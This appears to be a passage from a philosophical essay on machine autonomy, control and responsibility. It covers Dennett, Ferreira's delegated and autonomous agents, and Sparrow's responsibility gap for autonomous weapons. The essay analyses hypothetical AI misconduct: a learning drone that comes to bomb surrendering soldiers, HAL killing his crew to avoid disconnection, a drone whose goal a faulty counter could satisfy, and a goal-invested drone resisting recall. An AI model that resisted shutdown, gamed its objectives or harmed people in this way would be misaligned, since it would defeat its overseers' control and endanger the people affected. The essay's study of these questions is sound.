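They don't think learning would free a robot from its designer's control either. A robot with no aim would do nothing, so it would never learn anything. Somebody has to give it a starting aim, such as a score to maximise, and that aim guides everything it learns afterwards. For example, people chose the scoring that guided the practice of Physical Intelligence's laundry robots.

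Hakli and Mäkelä compare robots with companies and other groups, which people also create for their own purposes. A group can act only through its members, who keep control of what they do on its behalf. A robot differs, Hakli and Mäkelä say, because it eventually acts without continuous human control. They therefore agree with Dennett that a robot's makers may not be controlling it, and base their argument on where its values came from.

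Hakli and Mäkelä's argument faces a difficulty because people also have values that they didn't choose and can't get rid of. A baby dislikes pain and wants company long before it can reflect on anything, and hardly anyone loses these attitudes later. In reply to a similar objection, Hakli and Mäkelä say that it matters how someone's character came about, not whether outside causes determined it. But they also say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. If values instilled by a devil count as compelled, it is hard to see why values produced by evolution don't.

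They could answer that people can at least revise most of their other values. One of their examples is a son raised by a tyrannical soldier, who becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing and ends up as a peace activist. But for the sake of argument they have given their robot the same ability to reflect and change. The robot would keep its original basic aims, but the mercenary presumably kept his too.

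Wheeler describes one way a machine might revise its values. Some researchers think that brains revise theirs by Bayesian inference, a standard method in AI for updating probabilities from evidence. Suppose the drone's software assigns a probability of 0.8 to "finding people quickly matters most" and 0.2 to "keeping them safe matters most". The rescue team reprimands it for flying low over an injured man. If such a reprimand is four times as likely when safety matters most than when speed does, the probability for safety rises to 0.5. A second reprimand raises it to 0.8, and the drone starts to keep its distance.

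The drone has reversed a priority that its designers installed. But the designers also supplied the rule it used to update its priorities and the assumption that reprimands are evidence about what matters. A defender of Mele would say that this rule and this assumption are compelled. The reply, again, is that nobody chooses their first standards for revising their values, because they would need standards to choose by.

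Dennett's requirements for responsibility concern what an agent can do now. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996), a draft essay on the murderous computer in the film *2001*, he says that moral responsibility requires higher-order intentionality, such as desires about one's own desires. To manage more than a game of chess, he says, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would need fixed policies built in below its chess software, and something above it that watched for bad habits of thought, obsessions and dead ends. So Dennett expects even a machine that monitors its own thinking to contain rules it never chose.

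The dispute about history therefore remains. The best evidence for Mele's view is that most readers will feel that the dean has wronged Beth and that her new life isn't hers. But much of that feeling may come from the dean's destruction of values that Beth had spent years forming. The feeling seems weaker for the devil's creature, which lost nothing, and engineers who build a new drone are more like the devil than the dean. The drone's case would be much more like Beth's if it had spent ten years revising its priorities and the engineers then reset them.

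Wheeler thinks that explaining what makes a plan of life someone's own presumably requires an account of the self. Neither side has an account that settles the question for machines. Still, an engineered origin alone is a poor reason to deny that a goal is the machine's own, unless the critic can explain why a human being's unchosen origins are different.

### An owner who never intervenes

Suppose the rescue team has bought the drone outright, its maker sends no updates, and its designers have forgotten it. The team could stop the drone or give it a new goal at any moment, but has never done so in ten years. Does the team control it?

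Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, would classify the drone by who has authority over it. Ferreira first requires a system to be an agent, with perception, aims, some weighing of what matters, constraints and feedback. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation for it to act on that person's behalf. If nobody does, it is autonomous, even if all its goals came from outside. Ferreira gives the examples of a program that learns a game by playing against itself, which is autonomous, and a program that writes code for a developer, which is delegated.

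This definition avoids the argument about where goals come from. It also separates a mandate from ownership. Even an autonomous agent has an owner who keeps it running and can shut it down, and Ferreira regards that power as necessary for accountability. Revoking a mandate ends an agent's authority to act for someone but does not shut it down. Different people may hold the power to revoke the mandate and the power to shut the agent down, for example when a customer gives an agent its mandate but the vendor operates it.

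On this account, the search drone has been a delegated agent for all ten years, no matter how little the team did. If the team dissolved the mandate but kept the off switch, the drone would become autonomous, even though its software and the people able to turn it off would stay the same. The table applies Ferreira's definition and Dennett's idea of control to four situations, assuming the drone qualifies as an agent.

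| Situation | Does anyone outside control the drone? | Ferreira's classification |
|---|---|---|
| The team holds a mandate, watches and can step in | Yes, within limits | Delegated |
| The team holds a mandate, but the link has failed | No | Delegated |
| Nobody holds a mandate, and an owner with a switch never looks | No | Autonomous |
| A thief flies the drone while the team still holds the mandate | Yes, the thief | Delegated |

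Ferreira's definition helps work out whom an agent should answer to, but authority is different from control. The thief controls the machine without having authority over it, and a team whose link has failed still has authority over its machine but cannot control it.

A thermostat illustrates what "within limits" means in the first row. It heats a house below 18 degrees, cools it above 22, and does nothing in the range between, which engineers call a dead band. It doesn't determine whether the house is at 19 degrees or 21, but it would prevent the temperature from reaching 30. A team that watches the drone and would stop it from flying over the village has similar control. The team controls whether the drone stays away from the village, while the drone controls where it searches in the rest of the valley.

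By contrast, a team that never looks at the screen doesn't control the drone, even if its switch works perfectly. It wouldn't stop the drone at the village or anywhere else, because it wouldn't know where the drone was. It could take control at any time by turning on the screen, but it hasn't done so.

Harry Frankfurt described a similar case involving people in 1969. A man called Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to step in if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt thought Jones was fully responsible, because Black's readiness played no part in what Jones did. By the same reasoning, an override that nobody uses doesn't turn the drone's choices into its owner's choices.

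A functionalist should agree. If someone secretly cut the wire to the team's switch, the drone's processing would not change, so the cut could hardly give it new goals.

A drone that has information about the switch is an exception. Suppose the Ruminator predicts that the team will stop it near the village, and so it stays away. The switch then affects every flight, even if nobody touches it. If the team knows this, it can steer the drone by announcing new rules. A more sophisticated drone can therefore be easier to control from outside than a simple one.

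### Whether the machine has anything at stake

Some critics think the drone has no goals for its designers or its owner to control, because nothing matters to it. If it never finds the hiker, the hiker may die and the rescue team will be upset, but the drone will be no worse off.

Enactivists explain minds by the activity that keeps living things alive. They hold that a system has goals of its own only if it has constitutive autonomy, as a living cell does. A bacterium falls apart if it fails to find food, so its need for food comes from what it is, not from a designer. On this view, the drone's goal is its designers' goal, because success matters only to them.

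Mele's objection concerns how an agent got its values, while the enactivist's concerns what the system is doing now. A machine that gathered its own materials, replaced its own parts and would decay if it stopped could meet the enactivist's demand even if engineers had built it. Hakli and Mäkelä would still say that engineers had given it its aims.

Functionalists answer that whatever matters about self-maintenance is a kind of process, which doesn't have to run in living tissue. Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* quotes Dennett as saying that we are "robots made of robots made of robots" and that someone could in principle make us out of other materials, though he didn't expect anyone to do it.

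Many enactivists could accept that answer, since their demand still applies even if the machine doesn't have to be biological. A functionalist can go further and question the demand itself. A hunger striker pursues a political goal by refusing what her body needs, and few goals are more clearly a person's own. The enactivist may reply that only a creature with a life to lose could go on hunger strike. That is true, but it means that survival is a background condition for having such goals, not their source.

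In *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, Dennett (2018) calls self-control a basic feature of life, but a machine could meet his standard for simple autonomy without producing its own parts. Late in his career, though, he suspected that computers can't care about anything because nothing inside them is at risk.

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, turns this suspicion into a theory, proposing that a system's complex desire about the world must consist of simpler desires belonging to its parts. These parts must still want something in some basic way, whereas the simplest parts in Dennett's earlier method are mere mechanisms.

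The abstract's main illustration compares a company with a volunteer club. A company still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but a club's aims may change when it replaces a member, because they depend on what its members want. More exactly, the club's aims come from the Pareto frontier, the set of options where no member can be made better off without making another worse off.

| Activity | Ana | Ben | Cara |
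|---|---|---|---|
| Night searches | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Day searches | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| First-aid courses | 3 | 5 | 8 |

If Ana and Ben are the only members, the club has no reason to run first-aid courses, because both of them prefer day searches. If Cara replaces Ben, the courses are then on the frontier, because switching to anything else would disappoint her. A company that ran searches for money would offer the same services whichever of the three it employed.

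According to the abstract, such goals are also harder to fake. Someone could satisfy a company's desire for profit by altering numbers in a spreadsheet, but faking a club's satisfaction would mean fooling each member about something different. Similarly, if the search drone's only aim is to raise a counter marked "hikers found", a fault that raises the counter serves that aim as well as a rescue does. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had a complex model of the game but only a thin goal. The abstract suggests the same may be true of modern language models, and borrows Frankish's description of such systems as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they know a lot but want nothing.

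Both arguments have weaknesses. The club example shows that a group's goals can depend on its members' goals, but not that every real goal arises this way. A company, for instance, can pursue profit with great determination through many changes of staff. The argument about faking is weak because engineers could make the drone harder to fool by adding sensors, which would connect its goal more firmly to real hikers without giving any part of the drone a desire.

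The theory also needs a definition of the simplest kind of wanting. If the drone's battery controller counts as wanting to fly home, the requirement is too easy to meet, because the Recogniser's competing controllers would already make it a club. The abstract uses a stricter definition from Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist who studies how purposes arise in nature. In the simplest case, two processes that would each soon run down interfere with each other in a way that makes both last longer. They last because of the work they do, unlike a stone, which lasts only because it is hard to break. The drone's controllers don't maintain themselves in this way, since someone else supplies their power whether they win or lose.

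At the lowest level, desire homuncularism requires much the same thing as enactivism, but it adds a condition about how larger goals arise from smaller ones. The theory already includes the functionalist answer, because it defines the required pattern by what the pattern does and allows that non-biological systems could have it.

Giving a machine a stake in its goals would make its owner's control less secure. According to the abstract, a system indifferent to its goals is more like a tool and probably easier to shut down, while one with something at stake is more likely to fight for its goals. A rescue team that wanted a drone to care about hikers might therefore have to accept that it would resist being recalled before it had found one.

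## Who is responsible when the operator is gone

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon deliberately bombing a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly surrendered. Such an attack would be a war crime, so someone ought to answer for it, but Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be blamed.

Whether he is right depends on what has replaced the operator. The same strike could happen under four arrangements:

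- A pilot on the ground sees the white cloths on the screen and fires anyway.
- Software marks the column as a target, and a pilot presses "approve".
- A commander launches a drone with orders to attack enemy columns in a valley, and it finds this one by itself. Its software can't recognise surrender and doesn't change after launch. Call this the fixed drone.
- A commander launches a drone that can recognise surrender and at first holds fire. It keeps learning during the campaign, however, and after some weeks it has learned to attack. Call this the learning drone.

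| Arrangement | Which people knew of the surrender | Who could have prevented the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot fires | The pilot | The pilot, by holding fire |
| Pilot approves | The pilot, if the screen showed the white cloths | The pilot, or whoever decided what the screen would show |
| Fixed drone | Nobody | The commander, by not launching it there; the makers, by teaching it to recognise surrender |
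| Learning drone | Nobody | The commander, by not launching it; the makers, by restricting what it could learn |

The pilot who fires is to blame, because the pilot knew the soldiers were surrendering, could have held fire and has no excuse. An officer who ordered the strike would share the blame. No human knew of the surrender when either of the two drones that choose their own targets dropped its bomb. The learning drone did have that information, so it is tempting to blame the drone.

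### Whether the machine could be to blame

In 1981 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* reported that a robot had killed a repairman in Japan. The man had entered the workspace of a malfunctioning robotic arm without following the instructions for shutting it down, and the arm pushed him against a machine that crushed him. *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), Dennett's essay on the computer in *2001*, begins with this story. Dennett says that machines kill workers every day, and that this death made the news in Philadelphia because people imagine a robot might have a mind and so be capable of murder.

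The arm had operational autonomy, but nobody could sensibly blame it. English and American law requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, for a crime such as murder. In the definition Dennett quotes, this can be a purpose, a belief or negligence. The arm had no purpose concerning the man and no belief that he was there. It wasn't negligent either, because it could not have taken more care. The fixed drone is in much the same position. It can find a column and bomb it without help, but nothing in its software distinguishes a white flag from any other pale patch in the picture.

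Dennett thinks purposes and beliefs are enough for a guilty mind, even without feelings. Cold-blooded murderers are no less guilty for feeling no remorse, and Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could meet the legal requirement. He thinks many computer programs already have simple versions of purposes and beliefs.

Dennett's example is Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of a 1996 match that Kasparov went on to win. At one point Kasparov was attacking the computer's king, and Deep Blue worked out that it had time to take a stray pawn. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, would never have dared to do that. Dennett concludes that Deep Blue, not its designers, won the game. We may congratulate the designers, just as we may congratulate Kasparov's teachers and parents, who didn't win his games for him.

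The ability to win at chess falls far short of what a computer would need to be responsible for a death. Deep Blue is an intentional system, meaning we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. But it can't consider cheating, so it has no opportunity to do wrong in chess. Dennett contrasts it with a grandmaster who could save a life by deliberately losing, and whom we might blame for winning. To deserve such blame, a computer would need higher-order intentionality, and Deep Blue shows little sign of it. It avoids examining the same line of play twice, but only because its designers built that policy in, and it can't notice or criticise its own way of playing.

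The learning drone looks more promising, because it changes its own behaviour. Suppose it chooses the action with the lower penalty. Its makers set the penalty for killing people who have surrendered at 100 points. If the drone holds fire, it has to circle until ground troops arrive, and it estimates the penalty for waiting from experience. The first seven waits score 20 points each for fuel and time. Then the enemy shoots down waiting drones on three occasions, which score 400 points each, and the surviving drones share the data. The average penalty for waiting is now 134 points, so the drone bombs the next column that surrenders.

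This resembles one of the motives Sparrow suggests for his imaginary weapon, which calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The drone has the facts right, but it never considers whether prisoners' lives should be given a number at all, and no argument or experience could lead it to change the figure of 100. Dennett says, in discussing brainwashing as an excuse, that people who think for themselves must be open to persuasion and new evidence. The drone is open to evidence about fuel and losses but not about whether it is doing wrong, so by Dennett's standard it isn't responsible.

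HAL comes much closer to being responsible. Dennett points out that HAL notices when something is new, rather than only reacting to it, and tells the crew that he can't put certain suspicions out of his mind. But Dennett treats such higher-order thought as necessary for responsibility, not sufficient. HAL might have gone mad, or his training might have amounted to brainwashing. He might also plead self-defence, since the crew meant to disconnect him and he may not have understood that they could reverse this.

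Gounaris and Kosteletos, in *Licensed to Kill*, object to comparing a computer's developers to a player's coach. They say that if the comparison rests on the computer being the same sort of thing as the player, it assumes what it was supposed to prove. If it rests only on the two relationships working the same way, it is doubtful, because a computer's moves seem to depend on its developers' commands far more than a player's moves depend on a coach's. Coaching also has no obvious counterpart to the program.

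This seems too harsh on Dennett's point about the chess game. His evidence is that Deep Blue found moves its makers hadn't found, and that doesn't depend on any likeness between computers and people. But a machine can easily earn this kind of credit. A pocket calculator multiplies numbers that its makers never multiplied, and nobody admires it for doing so. To show that Deep Blue deserves praise or blame for finding the right move, Dennett would need it to resemble Kasparov in further ways, and he says himself that it doesn't.

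Gounaris and Kosteletos also give up the argument that a machine can't be to blame because its makers imposed its goals. They say the environment programs people as developers program machines, a comparison they attribute to Dennett. Armies and religious orders, for example, train their members for particular lives. Gounaris and Kosteletos concede that imposed goals can't distinguish machines from people until someone can say how much outside influence is too much.

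They remain sceptical for a different reason. Philosophers disagree about which mental states make an agent autonomous, with some proposing long-term plans and others emotions such as caring. Even if philosophers agreed, someone would still have to determine whether a given machine had those states. A military court trying the learning drone could quickly establish that it flew without a pilot, but it would have to settle both of these questions before reaching a verdict.

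### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow thinks it matters a great deal that someone can answer for a death in war. We owe it even to our enemies to value their lives enough that someone accepts responsibility for taking them. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it was done. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts can't prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the people responsible, and soldiers would then have less reason to obey the law.

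His argument can be set out like this:

1. An army may use a kind of weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon is sufficiently autonomous, its programmers can't fairly answer for what it does.
3. The commander who sends it can't either.
4. Nor can the weapon itself.
5. There is nobody else.

Sparrow concludes that armies must not use such weapons. He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, because accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that by their nature usually leave nobody at fault.

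He holds programmers responsible if they are careless. But if the makers have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, he thinks the army takes on the responsibility by using it. His more important reason for not blaming programmers is that an autonomous weapon can learn from experience and so do things they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

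The armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery, where the officer who orders the firing accepts the risk that a shell may land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but that a weapon that chooses its own targets is different because the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. He thinks punishing the commander for the weapon's choice becomes less fair as the weapon chooses more freely.

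Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if it would make sense to punish it, even if we are unable to do so. We could lock up, damage or destroy a robot, or fine one that earned wages, but he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever suffer in this way. If one did, he adds, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would have lost its main reason for sending machines to war.

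For Dennett, whether an agent can be blamed depends on what it can think about. Sparrow holds that it must also be able to suffer. A machine like HAL might meet Dennett's condition but not Sparrow's. Neither drone meets either condition, so both philosophers would look for someone else to blame.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't control but don't understand enough about what they are doing to deserve punishment. He thinks a range of agents are too independent for anyone else to be responsible for their actions, but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. Autonomous weapons seem likely to become agents of this kind and remain so.

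This is a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Andreas Matthias used the term in a 2004 paper about machines that learn.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers doesn't quite support his argument, because when a child soldier kills a civilian, most people don't conclude that nobody is responsible. They blame the adult who gave the child a rifle, and the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to use children under fifteen in combat. Sparrow could reply that the adult is guilty of using the child, not of this particular killing. He could make the same reply about the drones, and it is important for the learning drone.

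### The commander who sends it

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise about commanders. He argues that the premise holds only if commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and that they do have some. He also defends the more general idea that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

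Human armies offer some support for this. An officer might send a platoon to take a village, knowing that it shot its prisoners last time, and it might do so again. The officer is plainly to blame as well as the soldiers, even though they chose to shoot and are more autonomous than any drone. Sparrow writes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does, but he admits in a note that this oversimplifies. Others may share responsibility because they helped the agent or created the circumstances in which it acted. Someone who launches a weapon over a valley full of soldiers would seem to share responsibility in this way.

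Sparrow's distinction between the drone and the artillery shell is also hard to maintain for the fixed drone. He says that the sense in which an autonomous weapon "could" attack the wrong target must remain somewhat mysterious, because explaining it would require a theory of free will. But the fixed drone's error can be explained without one. Its software can't recognise surrender, so it will bomb any enemy column that surrenders in front of it. The commander may not know where or when that will happen, but an artillery officer doesn't know where a stray shell will land either.

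Whether a commander can foresee a strike on surrendering soldiers depends on how much the army uses the drone. Suppose enemy soldiers surrender in front of it about once in 200 flying hours, and it strikes them because it can't recognise surrender. A commander who launches it for one hour runs a 0.5 per cent risk of such a strike. If headquarters approves 1,200 flying hours over a campaign, and each hour carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one is about 99.8 per cent. The commander of the flight on which it happens may truthfully say that it was very unlikely, but the generals at headquarters can't if someone has told them what the drone can't recognise.

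The fixed drone therefore leaves a responsibility gap only if nobody could reasonably have known about its limitation. If the commander knew, the commander is to blame for launching it where soldiers were likely to surrender. The makers are to blame if they knew and concealed it, and the army is to blame if it never asked. These people may be guilty of recklessness or negligence rather than of deliberately killing prisoners, but Sparrow accepts that kind of responsibility in the case of artillery.

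### Tracking and tracing

Himmelreich's reply makes commanders responsible for weapons they control, but leaves open how much control they need. Campaigners and diplomats have often answered with the phrase "meaningful human control". Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who wanted the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. The United Nations experts now speak of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but Wood thinks the underlying idea is the same.

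In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define "meaningful human control" precisely. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information or options to make a real difference. They begin with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions, which has two conditions. The process that produces an action must respond to reasons, and it must be the agent's own. An agoraphobic who knows he should help an injured person in the street but can't leave the house fails the first condition, and someone acting on beliefs implanted by brainwashing fails the second.

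Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both conditions accordingly. The first becomes *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Testing this means asking what the system would do in different circumstances. A drone that tracks surrender would hold fire if the soldiers had surrendered, but not merely because they were carrying bed sheets.

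Good results in tests don't guarantee tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but it relied on the background. Most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, if every surrendering soldier in a drone's training pictures was standing on a road, the drone might learn to spare people on roads. It could pass every test that used similar pictures and then bomb soldiers who surrendered in a meadow.

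The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash. We trace the driver's responsibility back to the decision to drink, when they could still have chosen differently.

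A drone is under meaningful human control only if at least one person both understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Suppose the engineers know that the drone can't recognise surrender but think the army is responsible for how it's used. The commander accepts full responsibility but doesn't know about the problem. No one meets both parts of the condition, so the drone isn't under meaningful human control.

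Tracing is a demanding requirement for commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Mark Roorda's view that NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets would keep autonomous weapons under control without anyone approving each attack. They agree that a person can be in control from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that the procedures are sufficient. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would need to consider before launching such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could hack it, whether anyone could switch it off in time and how well its operators are trained. A general who is ordered to consider all this may still lack the knowledge to do it.

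This reply rejects Sparrow's premises about programmers and commanders as general claims. A weapon's independence doesn't by itself remove human responsibility, because engineers and armies can arrange for both conditions to hold. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a responsibility gap may open if either condition fails. They add that control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knows that a weapon can't obey the laws of war, but uses it anyway to gain an advantage, has meaningful control over it and is therefore guilty.

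Someone can still be to blame when tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. In the example of the engineers and the commander, someone decided to put the drone into service without making sure its users understood it, and that person can be blamed for the lack of control.

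### Weapons that extend a will and tools that replace one

Wood objects to the tracking condition. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit on a day when he expects a colleague with a medical condition that makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat doesn't respond to this moral reason, but it is still under his control. If Wood forgets to change the setting and the colleague falls ill as a result, Wood is at fault. Similarly, he says, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air has control of the rifle and is using it criminally.

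Wood therefore looks for control in the decisions people make before launch. They can choose a weapon with a short range, limit where and when it flies, and specify what it must detect before it attacks. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. An army could keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it at night, when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. He thinks control in the policy loop is enough. He also thinks that demanding control over each attack, as some campaigners do, would amount to a ban and rule out missile defences that hardly anyone objects to.

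Wood calls a weapon used in this way a *will-extending* system. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a square on the map and sends a weapon that can do it, the weapon carries out the soldier's intention. Wood denies that the weapon decides anything. It receives inputs and produces outputs, so it isn't an agent to which responsibility could pass. This reply to Sparrow is more radical than Himmelreich's. Sparrow's premises about the programmer and the commander both depend on the weapon making its own choices, and Wood thinks it makes none.

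Wood's examples support a claim about responsibility better than one about control. Nobody controls a bullet in the air, but we blame the shooter because anyone can see that it might kill someone when it falls. Wood could have answered Sparrow more simply, without stretching the word "control" so far, by saying that people can be responsible for things they no longer control if they released them knowing the danger.

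Wood contrasts such weapons with *will-offloading* systems, to which people hand over their judgement. His main example is software that recommends targets for a human to approve. People tend to trust a computer's recommendation, especially when it seems to rest on more information than they could read, and seeing it first affects how they think about everything that follows. If they simply defer, Wood says, they aren't meaningfully controlling anything, even though they make every final decision. He doesn't think all such software has this effect, since good design and training can prevent it.

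If the screen shows the white cloths and the pilot who approves the strike has time to look, that pilot is nearly as guilty as one who fires without any software. If the screen shows only a red symbol and the pilot has five seconds, the pilot knows almost nothing and could refuse only by distrusting the system in general, so most of the blame belongs to those who chose that display and that pace. Sparrow raises the same problem with fighter pilots who rely on computer-generated symbols to tell friend from enemy. He thinks a rule requiring human approval will avoid the responsibility gap for a while, but that armies will come under pressure to drop it because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link.

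It can be easier to say who is responsible for a drone that chooses its own targets within strict limits than for one that needs a pilot's permission. A commander who has studied the valley, knows what the drone can't recognise and restricts it to one hour at night has made a real decision, while the pilot responding to a red symbol may not have.

But the difference lies in how people use the system, not in what kind of system it is. Wood says that people who launch an autonomous weapon have to think through the whole engagement beforehand. They should, but nothing forces them to. A commander could accept the area, time and list of targets that a planning program suggests and press "launch" after five seconds, without ever really forming an intention for the weapon to carry out.

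### When the machine has learned

Wood's defence doesn't cover the learning drone. He assumes that people have ultimate control over a weapon's program, which he says excludes systems that learn in the field. He thinks armies probably shouldn't use such systems at all. He and Sparrow reach much the same conclusion about these weapons, although Wood still wouldn't say that they make decisions.

In the version with the points, it is fairly easy to blame the makers. They assigned points to prisoners' lives and let the drone learn that other things were worth more. They could have made the rule protecting prisoners absolute, so that no number of lost drones would outweigh it. Any competent engineer could have foreseen this problem, and Sparrow's argument does not excuse negligent programmers.

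A more careful team would be harder to blame. Suppose the makers forbid the drone to attack anyone it recognises as having surrendered, and it holds fire in all 1,000 of their simulated surrenders. The commander reads the results and launches it. During the campaign, enemy fighters several times wave white cloths and then open fire, and the network that recognises surrender learns to treat white cloths as a sign of an ambush. When a column really does surrender, the network no longer recognises it, so the rule doesn't apply and the drone attacks.

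Nobody intended or predicted this. Everyone had reason to trust the test results, but the tests were done before launch, and the network had changed by the time it ordered the strike. The makers and the commander both knew that the drone would keep learning, so they knew the results would go out of date, even if they couldn't say how.

Tracing applies here much as it does to the drunk driver. No one understood what the drone would do by the time of the strike, but someone had earlier chosen to release a weapon that nobody would understand for long. The comparison isn't exact, because drivers know what alcohol does to them, whereas the commander knew only that something might change. Still, that knowledge seems enough to blame the commander for the launch, at least if the drone carried bombs and there were people in the valley.

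It doesn't seem enough to make the commander guilty of killing prisoners. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some kinds of legal liability require only that a person caused the harm in a fairly simple way, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. A law could make the army compensate the families however careful it had been, but a court couldn't fairly convict the commander, who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the killings.

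So part of Sparrow's responsibility gap remains. The relatives can find out who took the risk, and why, but not who decided to kill these men after they had surrendered, because no person decided it and a drone can't answer for a decision. When a pilot fires, the pilot is the answer to both questions. Sparrow wants both answered, but anyone who thinks armies owe the relatives an answer only about the risk can reject his conclusion.

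A gap like this is also hard to maintain for long. After the first such strike, everyone involved knows that the drone can learn to ignore a white flag. A commander who launches it again without fixing the problem is taking a known risk, and the makers can't say that nobody could have predicted another such strike.

An army can also avoid the problem by separating learning from fighting. The drone would record what happened on each flight, and engineers would retrain the network on the ground, test it on the 1,000 surrenders again and load it only if it passed. The network would not change in flight, so engineers would have had a chance to discover its limitations beforehand. The drone would adapt more slowly to an enemy's new tactics, perhaps by a day or two. Commanders in the middle of a war may not accept that delay, but if they switch the learning back on, they can be blamed for that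 decision.
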